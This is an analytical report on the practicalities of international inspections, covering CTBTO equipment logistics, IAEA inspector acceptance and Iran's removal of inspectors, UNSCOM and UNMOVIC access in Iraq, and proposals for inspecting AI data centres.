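The Protocol exempts approved equipment from customs duties in the inspected state and in the member countries it passes through. But the exemption covers equipment "carried by members of the inspection team", and the clearance number is for aircraft transporting a team and its equipment. A difficult customs officer could argue that neither covers a cargo aircraft with no inspectors on board. The CTBTO could avoid the argument by putting a few team members on each freight flight.

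The Protocol doesn't waive air safety rules for equipment. International rules bar spare lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, and cargo aircraft can generally carry them only at 30% charge or less. Generators have to be drained of fuel, and the small radioactive sources used to test detectors need special packaging and papers. Governments can grant exemptions in an emergency, but that may mean asking several countries along the route.

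These rules cause hours of delay before departure and again after arrival. A missing declaration can keep a box off the aircraft, so it is safer to pack dangerous goods separately than to spread them through the shipment. When the team arrives, it has to find fuel and recharge the batteries before it can use some of its equipment.

A large freighter carries around 100 tonnes, so a shipment like the one to Namibia would need at least two. The equipment can arrive in stages. The treaty requires the team to land within six days and start work within another three, and a first aircraft could carry aftershock sensors, radiation detectors and enough tents to begin. Drilling equipment can come much later, because the team can't drill until the Council has approved it in a separate vote.

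### One store or several

The CTBTO keeps its equipment together in Austria. It could instead place sets in several regions, which would shorten the last flight. How much time this saves depends on whether the equipment is ready when the Council votes. Let *D* be the hour of the decision, *R* the hour when the equipment is packed and loaded, and *F* the length of the flight. The CTBTO can't give notice before the decision, and the notice period is 24 hours. If the aircraft also waits for the decision before it leaves, then

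arrival = max(*D* + 24, max(*D*, *R*) + *F*)

The figures in the table are invented. In this example, the Council decides at hour 96, the flight takes 12 hours from Austria or 4 hours from a regional store, and loading takes the same time at either place.

| Equipment loaded by | Arrival from Austria | Arrival from a regional store |
|---|---|---|
| hour 90 | hour 120 | hour 120 |
| hour 120 | hour 132 | hour 124 |
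| hour 140 | hour 152 | hour 144 |

In the top row, regional storage saves no time because the team has to wait out the notice period anyway. In the bottom row it saves 8 hours, just enough to meet the six-day deadline. But the CTBTO could save more time by loading faster in Austria, which would help with inspections in every region. If the Council decided before hour 96, freight would be more likely to determine when the team could start, and a regional store would be more useful.

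The cost of duplicate equipment has to be weighed against those few hours. If a regional set cost about as much as the contributions in kind to the Jordan exercise, three would cost about $30 million, excluding buildings and staff. They might not be needed for an inspection for many years, and the CTBTO is already short of money.

Calibration is also easier with a single store, because one group of technicians can test every detector against the same reference sources and notice when one drifts. With several stores, the CTBTO would have to post specialists to each, send them from one to the next or ship the instruments back to Austria. An instrument that missed its calibration could not be certified, and the inspected state would be entitled to refuse to let it past the airport.

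Each extra store would also need guards and legal protection from its host government, which might one day be the suspected state or friendly to it. To prevent tampering, the INF parties required both sides to be present when a store was opened, but that arrangement involved only two governments, each with equipment to protect. A regional store would serve many states that might be inspected, and they could hardly all be present whenever it was opened. With a single store, though, a fire or a closed airport in Austria could delay an inspection anywhere in the world.

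Tents, generators and vehicles make up much of the bulk of a field camp and take much of the time to move, but tampering with them is less likely to falsify a radiation reading than tampering with the detectors. The CTBTO could store the camp equipment in several regions or hire it, and the Protocol already allows the organization to ask the inspected state to supply equipment. The detectors could still be stored in Austria and travel with the inspectors on a smaller aircraft, which would be easier to charter at short notice.

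## Nuclear safeguards: accepted inspectors, visas and regional offices

The CTBTO has yet to carry out a real inspection, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, make about 3,000 visits a year. They apply safeguards, which are checks that a country isn't diverting nuclear material to weapons. They measure uranium and plutonium, compare the results with the operator's accounts, and service the cameras and seals that guard the material between visits. Because the work is continuous, having enough accepted inspectors with valid visas within reach of the plants matters more to the IAEA than any single flight.

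### Thirty days to accept, or three months to reject

Nearly every non-nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow a model text from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153. More than 140 countries have since added an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and is based on a 1997 model, INFCIRC/540.

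Under either text, the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member governments, must first approve an official as an inspector. Under a comprehensive agreement, the director general then writes to each country where the official might work, giving the person's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The government has 30 days to reply, a period the IAEA had adopted by 1961. The official can work in that country only if its government accepts.

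Where an inspector needs a government's explicit acceptance, a government that misses the deadline to reply leaves the IAEA without an inspector. Under the Additional Protocol, a state accepts an official by default unless it rejects the person within three months of being notified of the Board's approval. The Protocol treats the notification as received seven days after the IAEA sends it by registered mail, so a state can't delay the start of the period by replying late, as it can under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

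| Rule | Comprehensive agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| State's time to answer | 30 days | 3 months |
| Effect of silence | inspector not accepted | inspector accepted |
| Reason needed to reject someone | none | none |
| Time to issue a visa | "as quickly as possible" | 1 month from the request |
| Validity of the visa | no minimum | at least 1 year, for repeated entry |

The Protocol also requires the state to renew the visa as long as it accepts the inspector. NTI (2021), an American research group, lists these visas among states' main duties under the Protocol.

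The older procedure can be quicker when a government is willing, since it might accept an inspector within 30 days and issue the visa a few days later. Under the Protocol, if a government never replies, the IAEA has to wait three months and a week for acceptance and then up to another month for the visa, so a new inspector might not be able to travel for more than four months. But the IAEA can calculate that wait in advance, and for people it will employ for several years, a predictable wait is probably better than one that might be shorter but might never end.

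Acceptance is not permanent under either text. The IAEA's model agreement lets a state object to an inspector when the IAEA proposes the person or "at any other time after a designation has been made", and the IAEA must then propose someone else. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the nuclear agreements do not delay such an objection or protect a team already announced. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the Board "with a view to appropriate action", a phrase the agreement does not define.

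### Offices in Tokyo and Toronto

For routine inspections, the IAEA must give 24 hours' notice at plants that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice at most others. The Additional Protocol allows access to other places on 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already working at a site can ask to see another building there on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases.

The comprehensive agreement also lets the IAEA carry out some routine inspections at random and without notice. But when inspectors come from abroad, the IAEA must tell the state where and when they will arrive. This gives the government some warning of a surprise visit, which it doesn't get when the inspector already lives in the country.

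The IAEA has had regional offices in Toronto since 1979 and in Tokyo since 1984. Inspectors live nearby and work from these offices, with technicians and a local stock of seals, cameras and radiation detectors. Both host countries need frequent visits and are a long way from Vienna. Japan has many reactors, several fuel plants and a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in the far north of Honshu. Canada's reactors take in new fuel while running, so used fuel comes out almost daily, whereas most other reactors release it only during a shutdown every year or two.

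For an unannounced inspection, the regional office sends an available inspector with instruments from its own store. Nobody has to apply for a visa, book a flight or clear equipment through customs, and the operator can first learn of the visit when the inspector reaches the gate. In Canada, inspectors may arrive unannounced while a plant is moving used fuel into dry storage. The state can send its own officials with the inspectors only if this doesn't delay them, so it also needs people on call.

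A local office also saves working time. Suppose a plant needs 12 one-day visits a year from two inspectors. If they were based nearby, they would spend a total of 24 working days on these visits. If they came from Vienna and spent a day travelling each way, they would spend 72. The IAEA would then tend to make fewer, longer visits, which are easier to predict.

A government that wanted advance warning of inspections could still watch the regional office and see which inspectors left with equipment. Japan and Canada have little reason to do this. Their record is good evidence that resident inspectors make short-notice inspections practical and affordable, but we can't judge from it how well such an office would work in a country that was trying to hide something.

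Iran provides the closest thing to a test of these arrangements. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it agreed to issue long-term visas, provide inspectors with working space at its nuclear sites and raise the number of accepted inspectors to between 130 and 150. Inspectors rotated, with some nearly always in the country. The IAEA (2023) last verified the commitment on numbers in September 2023, the month Iran began to remove the agency's most expert inspectors in bulk.

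### Iran's removal of the enrichment experts

On 16 September 2023 Iran told the IAEA that it was withdrawing its acceptance of several inspectors. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Grossi (2023) said they made up about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. They specialised in enrichment, the process that raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope used in reactor fuel and in bombs.

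The IAEA would not publish the number of inspectors Iran had barred. One diplomat said it was eight, all of them French or German, according to VOA's *Iran's Barring of Inspectors Is Serious Blow to IAEA's Work, Grossi Says* (2023). If that is right, the core group had about 24 members. More than 100 other inspectors could still enter. That December, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, put the total at 120, Iran International reported.

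Iran, then, had removed fewer than one inspector in ten, but the same diplomat told reporters that only one enrichment expert was left on the team. If, for example, there had been nine such experts, each spending one week in four in Iran, about two would have been in the country on an average day. With only one left on that schedule, there would be none for three weeks out of four.

In January 2023, an experienced inspector noticed that Iran had subtly changed a cascade, a group of linked centrifuges, without reporting it. A less experienced inspector might never have asked about it. The change had caused enrichment to spike to 83.7%, when Iran's declared maximum was 60% and weapons-grade uranium is around 90%. Iran later gave an explanation that the IAEA found was not inconsistent with its own information. According to several diplomats, the inspector was a Russian expert whom Iran barred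 later that year, shortly before the others.

Iran's Foreign Ministry relied on Article 9 of the country's safeguards agreement, Iran International reported, and Grossi accepted that the agreement "formally permitted" the step. The ministry's spokesman complained that the United States and three European countries had misused the IAEA's Board for political ends, according to TASS. In October, Eslami reportedly said the inspectors came from three European countries with a record of "harsh political behaviors", whereas diplomats had described two nationalities. The third country may have been Britain, but a diplomat quoted by Dawn (2023) said the team already had no British or American inspectors.

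In both statements, Iran was responding to votes and speeches by the inspectors' governments, and it did not accuse any of these inspectors of spying or breaking a rule. Grossi called this link "extreme and unjustified", according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), and wrote to Eslami that the withdrawals risked impeding inspections, which is the condition in Article 9 for taking a dispute to the Board. Eslami replied that this argument "lacks any legal basis", but said he was looking for ways to meet Grossi's request.

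Grossi also called the measure unprecedented, which is questionable because Iran barred 38 inspectors in January 2007, a month after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. The 2023 list was much shorter but did more damage because it concentrated on inspectors with one particular skill.

Iran seems to have had the stronger case on each individual inspector, since the agreement lets it object to anyone. The IAEA's better argument was about the combined effect of the withdrawals. But the Board could do little beyond passing a resolution, and in June 2024 it called on Iran to reverse them (IAEA, 2025). Iran wrote that month that its position had not changed. Grossi eventually conceded that the "ship has sailed", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Return of Barred Inspectors to Iran Unlikely*. In November 2024 Iran agreed to consider accepting four other experienced inspectors, the IAEA (2024)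 reported.

The duty to propose replacements did not help much either. A senior diplomat estimated that probably fewer than five other experts with the necessary knowledge were available. Few countries have people with this experience, and those that do are reluctant to let them go.

### Who could enter after the attacks of June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined nine days later. The IAEA stopped its inspections immediately. By the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council determined that certain conditions were met.

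From then on, an accepted inspector with a valid visa also needed political approval for each visit. The Council gave its first approval in August, for inspectors to oversee refuelling at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to IRNA's *IAEA inspectors' return to Iran approved by Supreme National Security Council* (2025). Iran International quoted Eslami as telling reporters that "two inspectors came, observed the process and left."

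Iran wanted to make this the general rule. In a draft agreement that August, it proposed that the IAEA request inspections of undamaged facilities "on a case by case basis". For damaged facilities, Iran would first deliver a report, and the two sides would then negotiate access. This would have restored the visit-by-visit permission that safeguards agreements are meant to avoid. The IAEA replied that Iran could not suspend its existing agreement under any circumstances.

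On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed a compromise in Cairo on procedures for inspections. The IAEA (2025) explained that the text is not public because it is a document for carrying out safeguards. Within two days the IAEA had notified Iran of inspections at four undamaged facilities in Tehran and seven more inspections at Isfahan. Iran at first allowed inspection only at one research reactor in Tehran, although the inspectors had given 14 days' notice, according to the IAEA's November 2025 report. Two months later Iran wrote that any cooperation depended on a decision by its Supreme National Security Council.

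Access widened for a while. Iran declared the Cairo agreement over on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution demanding more information, but it kept admitting some inspectors. According to the IAEA's February 2026 report, inspectors had by then visited every undamaged facility except a power plant in early construction. The United States and Israel attacked again the day after the report's date, and inspections stopped. The table covers Iran's declared nuclear facilities.

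| Period | What inspectors could visit |
|---|---|
| 13 June to late August 2025 | nothing |
| Late August 2025 to 27 February 2026 | 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities, at least once each |
| 28 February to 31 May 2026 | nothing |
| 1 to 3 June 2026 | Bushehr |
| 4 June to 11 September 2026 | nothing |
| 12 to 15 September 2026 | Bushehr |

According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), Grossi told the Board in November 2026 that Bushehr was the only site inspected in the previous quarter. Inspectors had not entered any of the bombed facilities since June 2025. They had also never seen a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before the first attacks. The IAEA does not know the plant's exact location.

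Iran had hardened its conditions by then. In August 2026 Eslami ruled out visits to the damaged sites until a protocol for wartime inspections was approved, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran's ambassador argued that holding the country responsible for the disruption was blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

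The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical reason now kept inspectors out. The United States is poorly placed to complain, since it took part in the bombing and made the threats that Iran cites. Still, danger alone can't explain which sites Iran has opened. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records four Iranian reports of attacks on the Bushehr site between March and April 2026, yet inspectors worked there in early June. Bushehr runs on low-enriched Russian fuel, so Iran gives away little by letting them in.

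Because inspectors have been kept out of the other sites, the IAEA is uncertain about the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% that it estimates Iran had when the attacks began. Under the agency's own standards, inspectors should check such material every month, but by December 2026 they had not done so for almost 18 months. The IAEA has repeatedly said it is ready to return at short notice, and it may well be, since it still has accepted inspectors. But when they return to the enrichment plants, they will have to work out what happened to the uranium and the centrifuges, and many of the people best able to do this are no longer on the list.

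### Should a state have to give a reason?

A government has sensible grounds for wanting to reject inspectors without giving a reason. Inspectors see the inside of sensitive plants, and some come from countries whose intelligence services would like to know what they saw. If the government suspects an inspector, its evidence may come from an informant or an intercepted message that it can't reveal. Giving a reason would also mean accusing a named person of spying, possibly wrongly, and refusing without one avoids that dispute. A government without this right might not agree to inspections at all.

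An incident in 2025 made Iran's fears more concrete. After an inspection of the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 14 May, two inspectors took some pages describing its interior back to Vienna, when they should have left them in the IAEA's office at the plant. The agency returned the pages on 26 May and told Iran of the mistake the next day, less than four weeks before the United States bombed Fordow.

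In August Iran withdrew its acceptance of both inspectors. The IAEA called this unjustified because the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and nobody had breached confidentiality. There is no public evidence that they helped anyone plan the attack. But this time Iran was objecting to specific conduct, and many governments would have reacted the same way. In November 2026 Iran raised a new concern about confidentiality, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on the Iranian nuclear programme.

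A government that can reject inspectors without giving a reason can use that right as easily against a competent inspector as against a suspected spy, and outsiders can't tell which it feared. A cheating state would want to remove anyone who has noticed an undeclared change to a cascade. Other inspectors may also become more cautious if they see a colleague lose access after an awkward discovery.

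Objections based on nationality make this worse. Enrichment experts tend to come from the few countries with enrichment industries, and several of these are among Iran's sharpest critics on the Board. A government that rejects inspectors from countries that criticize it can therefore deprive the team of rare enrichment expertise without mentioning that expertise.

New START avoided the problem by allowing objections to inspectors only on a few grounds. This limit suited two governments that expected each other's inspectors to be looking for intelligence and relied on escorts to control what the inspectors saw. It would be harder to persuade a state to accept the same limit if its inspectors came from dozens of countries, some hostile to it.

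A treaty could instead let states keep the right to reject inspectors without explanation, but set a minimum number of accepted inspectors for each essential skill. A rejection that took a state below the minimum would take effect only once the state had accepted a replacement with the same skill. Suppose that Iran had been required to accept at least eight enrichment experts. Only one accepted expert was left after the withdrawals, and at most four others were available, so Iran would have had to keep at least three of the eight it barred, though it could have chosen which ones. The treaty would also need a deadline for issuing visas, to prevent a refusal like Syria's.

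## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: inspectors with their own aircraft and a base in the country

Iraq had no right to reject inspectors after the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in early 1991. That April, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* set the terms of the ceasefire, which required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to carry out inspections for these weapons and asked the IAEA to deal with the nuclear programme.

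UNSCOM inspected in Iraq from June 1991 to December 1998. Its successor, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), did so from November 2002 to March 2003. Unlike Japan and Canada, Iraq had not invited its inspectors. Many of their staff still lived in the country, so, like the IAEA's inspectors in Tokyo and Toronto, they could make a surprise visit without crossing a border.

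### Rights of entry without an inspector list

The UN Secretary-General proposed the terms of entry in a letter of 6 May 1991, and Iraq's foreign minister accepted them eleven days later. The letters are in the United Nations *Juridical Yearbook* for 1991. Under their terms, UNSCOM told Iraq the names of its experts, but Iraq had no right to object to any of them.

Iraq still issued visas, but it had to do so quickly and let people, equipment and aircraft in and out "without delay or hindrance". A later agreement exempted the UN observers on the border with Kuwait from visa rules. Visas may not have delayed UNSCOM much, though. One team that landed in October 1991 received its visas in the airport terminal, according to the team's log in GulfLINK (1997), a US government archive on the Gulf War.

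Iraq also agreed to accept UN-registered aircraft and UN-licensed crews. The letters did not provide for clearance numbers, agreed air routes or deadlines for flight plans. This gave Iraq fewer legal grounds for delaying a flight but left more open to dispute. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* later advised that an inspectorate's mandate should be as specific as possible, because both sides will probably exploit loose wording.

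The inspectors could bring in and install whatever equipment they needed, with no approved list to limit them, and send samples abroad for analysis. They could travel inside Iraq without advance notice, choose any site and inspect several at once. Iraq had to provide their offices free of charge and could not enter them without permission.

Iraq soon disputed UNSCOM's right to fly its own helicopters, so the Council affirmed it in Resolution 707 in August 1991. The resolution demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" and flights throughout Iraq by aeroplane and helicopter "without interference of any kind", according to the United Nations record. In October, Resolution 715 approved plans for long-term monitoring, which Iraq did not accept until late 1993. Resolution 1441 of November 2002 renewed the rights of entry and travel for UNMOVIC. It also gave inspectors immediate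 access to presidential sites and let them freeze a site while they inspected it, according to a summary by USINFO (2002), a US government information service.

### The route through Bahrain and Cyprus

UNSCOM set up a gateway in Bahrain in the summer of 1991, with two aircraft to carry people and supplies into Iraq. Visiting inspectors met there for briefings and training, which normally lasted a few days to a week, according to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007).

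According to the October 1991 log, the team spent six days on training and preparation for a journey of about five hours. The six days included a two-day delay while officials settled the details of helicopter support. The team then flew from Bahrain in a German military transport and landed about two and a half hours later at Habbaniyah, an air base west of Baghdad, because the capital's airport was still closed after the war. The drive to Baghdad took another two and a half hours.

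Over time UNSCOM moved more of its work into Iraq. In December 1993 it had 23 staff in Bahrain and 77 in Baghdad, according to a United Nations report. The following year it opened a monitoring centre in Baghdad's Canal Hotel. Resident teams based there monitored factories that could have returned to making weapons, while visiting teams still flew in to search for undeclared weapons.

UNMOVIC copied most of this network but ran its flights from Larnaca in Cyprus. The figures for its staff and aircraft come from UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003).

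| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC, February 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Bahrain | Larnaca |
| Transport into Iraq | two aircraft in 1991 | one chartered L-100, a civilian version of the Hercules |
| Helicopters in Iraq | 6 | 8 |
| Staff in Iraq | up to 100 at the Baghdad centre in 1998 | 202, including 84 inspectors |
| Office outside Baghdad | none | Mosul, with 28 staff |

UNMOVIC found that the L-100 was very reliable and rarely delayed an inspection. But relying on a single aircraft is risky, and UNMOVIC doubted that anyone could repeat such a record with so few aircraft and crew.

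UNMOVIC began inspections on 27 November 2002, 19 days after the Security Council passed Resolution 1441. A week after the resolution, Dawn reported that dozens of experts and technicians planned to reach Baghdad on the 18th to set up offices and communications. UNSCOM had needed about two months to get its first team into Iraq in 1991. UNMOVIC was better prepared, having spent more than two years training inspectors, writing procedures and buying equipment.

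### Hours by road, or less by helicopter

Once a team was in Baghdad, it could leave for a site without a notice period, as soon as it had vehicles and an interpreter. The only unavoidable delay was the journey. UNMOVIC recorded that UNSCOM's teams usually did not tell their Iraqi escorts which site they were inspecting until they reached it.

Press statements by the IAEA and UNMOVIC give the distances for some inspections in January 2003. The travel times in the table are estimates that assume average speeds of 80 kilometres an hour by road and 200 by helicopter.

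| Site | Distance from Baghdad | Estimated journey |
|---|---|---|
| Al Meelad, a military research site | 40 km by road | 30 minutes |
| Ukhaider ammunition store | 120 km by road | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Sharqat, a former nuclear site | 240 km by helicopter | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Kubaisa cement factory | 250 km by road | 3 hours 10 minutes |

A team that took an hour to get ready would have reached Al Meelad about an hour and a half after the decision to inspect, and Kubaisa after a little over four hours. An INF short-notice inspection could take 29 hours, counting only from when notice was given.

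Helicopters helped most with distant sites, although they couldn't always land. On 9 January 2003, three turned back because of bad weather at the site, the IAEA (2003) reported. A heavy helicopter could also carry a vehicle for the team, as one did on the flight to Sharqat (IAEA, 2003).

The Mosul office, which opened in the first week of January 2003, helped inspections in the north more. Mosul is about 400 kilometres from Baghdad by road, or five hours at the speed assumed in the table. UNMOVIC said that basing inspectors there let them carry out more inspections and reach sites faster without warning. It planned a similar office in Basra, in the south, but the war began before the office opened.

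Short journeys also allowed far more frequent inspections. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in 16 weeks, an average of more than six a day. The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START in nine years. Many of UNMOVIC's visits were probably simpler than counting warheads at a missile base, but a state with something to hide would still have had to be ready for one on any day.

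### Who could see the inspectors leave

The IAEA reported that in January 2003 a man stopped a convoy of inspectors as it turned onto the road outside the Canal Hotel and jumped into the driver's seat of the leading vehicle. The incident shows how easily anyone outside the hotel could see a team set off, and the Iraqi government could have posted someone there every morning to watch.

Iraqi officials, usually called minders, also accompanied the inspectors. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in February 2003 that there had sometimes been five minders for each inspector, according to the text on Al-Bab. An Iraqi account in *The Ongoing Monitoring System* describes a liaison officer at every monitored site, whose job was to take instructions from the government's monitoring office. If someone in Baghdad guessed a convoy's destination, a phone call to the liaison officer would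 have reached the site long before the inspectors did.

The warning a site received could therefore be as long as the journey. A convoy heading west would have given Kubaisa up to three hours' warning, although the government would also have had to alert every other suspicious site along the road. If several teams left at about the same time, the government would have had more sites to alert and less idea which ones the teams would inspect. A short journey was still the best protection against warning, because a site half an hour away would have had little time to act even if the government guessed correctly.

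UNMOVIC reported in February 2003 that in more than 550 inspections it had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew its inspectors were coming. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a site where staff had used a warning to hide material might have looked like one that had none. UNSCOM had a better test at sites where it had installed cameras, because the recordings sometimes showed whether staff had started preparing before the team arrived.

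UNSCOM's teams shared vehicles, medics, interpreters and helicopters, which made it harder to keep their destinations secret within the inspectorate. They had to coordinate at weekly meetings, but tried to reveal as little as possible about where they were going. Sometimes they revealed too little, and two teams arrived at the same site at the same time. UNMOVIC addressed this by making one division responsible for planning all inspections.

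An hour or less may be enough to hide papers. UNMOVIC doubted that any inspection, however fast, could stop people from hiding or destroying documents.

Inspectors who reached a site quickly could still be kept out. In June 1991 Iraq refused to let a nuclear inspection team into a military camp. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that an American satellite filmed cranes loading giant discs onto dozens of tank transporters, which took them to another camp six miles away. The discs were equipment for enriching uranium. The team's leader heard within hours, by way of Bahrain. But when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying such equipment, Iraqi guards fired shots to deter them.

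### Disputes over helicopters and landing rights

For three months in 1991 Iraq refused to let UNSCOM bring in its own helicopters. It wanted the inspectors to use Iraqi aircraft, which would have let the government know where each team was going and ground flights at will. On 6 September it blocked the first team that planned to use UN helicopters, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*.

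Iraq gave in later that month, after demands from the Security Council and warnings from the United States. In early October a team of 20 took off from a military airfield in Baghdad. The Los Angeles Times (1991) noted that a lack of transport had confined earlier teams to the Baghdad area.

In the next major dispute, Iraq refused on 7 January 1993 to let certain UN aircraft land in Baghdad, according to a letter from President George H. W. Bush to Congress in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*. The ban affected both UNSCOM and the observers on the Kuwaiti border, and Iraq said it could not guarantee the safety of their flights. The Security Council called the ban a "material breach" of the ceasefire on 8 January and repeated its warning three days later.

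American, British and French aircraft then bombed sites in southern Iraq. According to UNSCOM, Iraq told it on 19 January, twelve days after the ban began, that it could resume its flights. The bombing probably influenced Iraq's decision, but it is hard to say how much of the bombing was about the inspectors. The Independent reported that Iraqis had also crossed into Kuwait to seize weapons, and Bush described the raids of 18 January as protecting coalition aircraft from Iraqi air defences.

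Iraq continued its obstruction after UNSCOM won back the right to fly. In a report that June, the United Nations complained that Iraq was trying to restrict how UNSCOM used its rights in the field.

Similar arguments arose again in 2002. American and British aircraft patrolled "no-fly zones" in the north and south, where they barred Iraqi military flights. Iraq wanted to send its own helicopters into these zones alongside UNMOVIC's, so that minders could follow the inspectors. UNMOVIC settled the dispute by offering the minders seats on its helicopters.

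High-altitude surveillance flights took longer to settle, and Iraq did not formally accept them until 10 February 2003. An American U-2 flew the first one for UNMOVIC a week later, nearly 12 weeks after inspections had resumed. The delay left the inspectors without wide aerial coverage for most of the inspection period, though Iraq had some reason to be wary of an American spy plane while American forces were gathering nearby.

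### American inspectors and the spying allegations

In the autumn of 1997 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM's American inspectors leave. The Security Council responded on 12 November with Resolution 1137, which restricted foreign travel by Iraqi officials who had obstructed inspections. Iraq expelled the Americans the next day.

Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, withdrew most of the other inspectors rather than let Iraq decide who could serve. Russia then negotiated with the Iraqi government, and the inspectors, including the Americans, returned about a week after the expulsion. UNSCOM had insisted on a full team, as the OPCW later did in Syria, but it succeeded in days instead of years. It had much stronger support, since the United States was openly considering military action.

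Iraq continued to complain about the inspectors' nationalities. In January 1998 it alleged that a new team of 16 included nine Americans and five Britons, according to a question in the UK Parliament (1998). More broadly, it claimed that UNSCOM collected intelligence for governments that might attack Iraq.

UNSCOM depended on those governments. It had no regular budget at first, and states lent it inspectors, helicopters and laboratories. Most of its experts remained on their own governments' payrolls. Representatives of some states briefed teams in Bahrain, and the United States supplied a U-2. In a memoir quoted by SourceWatch's *UNSCOM*, Richard Clarke, an American official, described planning a forward base in Bahrain with experts from the United States and Britain. The British government told Parliament that the Bahrain office was "quite independent" of the American military base there.

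In January 1999, weeks after UNSCOM left Iraq, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi security services. Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for anyone. UNMOVIC, its successor, wrote that there was a strong perception that UNSCOM was "compromised" and under American influence, and that outsiders could not easily tell whether staff on loan answered only to UNSCOM.

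The allegations made it harder to dismiss Iraq's objections to American inspectors as a pretext. An inspectorate that chooses its own staff and has its own aircraft is especially useful to an intelligence service, because the host can't easily keep out the people or equipment it suspects. But the allegations do not show that UNSCOM's findings were wrong. Iraq had hidden a biological weapons programme, and in 1995 it admitted to deliberately concealing weapons and documents.

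UNMOVIC tried to become more independent. It employed nearly all its inspectors itself, hired aircraft from companies in four countries and bought commercial satellite images. Governments could give it intelligence but were to receive none in return, which may have discouraged some from sharing it. Iraq was still suspicious, and in January 2003 its officials complained that inspectors were asking "intelligence-related" questions, RFE/RL reported.

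### What the threat of force achieved

UNMOVIC thought its right to go anywhere at any time was "unlikely to be a blue print for future inspections". Iraq had accepted it after losing a war, while under economic sanctions and threatened with further attacks. A government that joins a treaty voluntarily might agree to host resident inspectors, as Japan and Canada have, but it would probably want some control over who they are and what aircraft and equipment they use.

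The Washington Institute, an American research group, found that the Security Council responded to Iraqi challenges with "diminishing vigor" after the Gulf War. According to UNSCOM, Iraq turned away an inspection team in June 1996, the day after the Council had demanded immediate access.

Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM on 31 October 1998. On 16 December, Butler withdrew the inspectors just before American and British forces began bombing. The evacuation went smoothly, with help from Iraqi security staff. The inspectors could not return for almost four years, and from abroad they could make little use of the offices, vehicles and local knowledge they had built up.

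Iraq used part of that time to develop missiles that exceeded the 150-kilometre limit. UNMOVIC concluded that Iraq had done such work only while inspectors were away, except for some projects in 1992 and 1993 that stopped once regular monitoring began. This suggests that resident inspectors deterred cheating, although sanctions and the risk of attack probably did too.

When inspectors came back, Iraq was much more cooperative. According to Al-Bab, Blix told the Council that by late January 2003 Iraq had let UNMOVIC into every site it wanted to inspect, promptly in all but one case. In March Blix suggested that strong outside pressure might explain why access was so much easier than in UNSCOM's time. By then a large American force was waiting in the region. The UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

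## Proposed inspections of AI data centres

No international agreement in force in December 2026 gives foreign or international inspectors a right to enter an AI data centre. In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence" and Beijing calls AI, with a channel for communicating about incidents. The dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and neither government's description of it mentions inspections. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

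The closest existing practice is the US export-control check, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can verify whether advanced chips are still where the buyer said they would be. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how inspectors would compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with export records. They consider such visits effective but too expensive for routine use. They add that once a foreign company owns the chips, tracing them may be impractical without a formal arrangement between the two governments.

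### The draft superintelligence agreement

The most detailed proposal is the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. It would ban large training runs (the computations that create AI models) and move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into declared data centres within 120 days. An Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would oversee the inspectorate.

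| Matter | What the draft provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | American and Chinese inspectors approve medium-sized training runs in person | who may join a challenge inspection |
| Acceptance | the inspected and requesting states both approve the team, from lists kept in advance | deadlines for replying, later objections |
| Visas | nothing for inspectors | whether and when a state must issue them |
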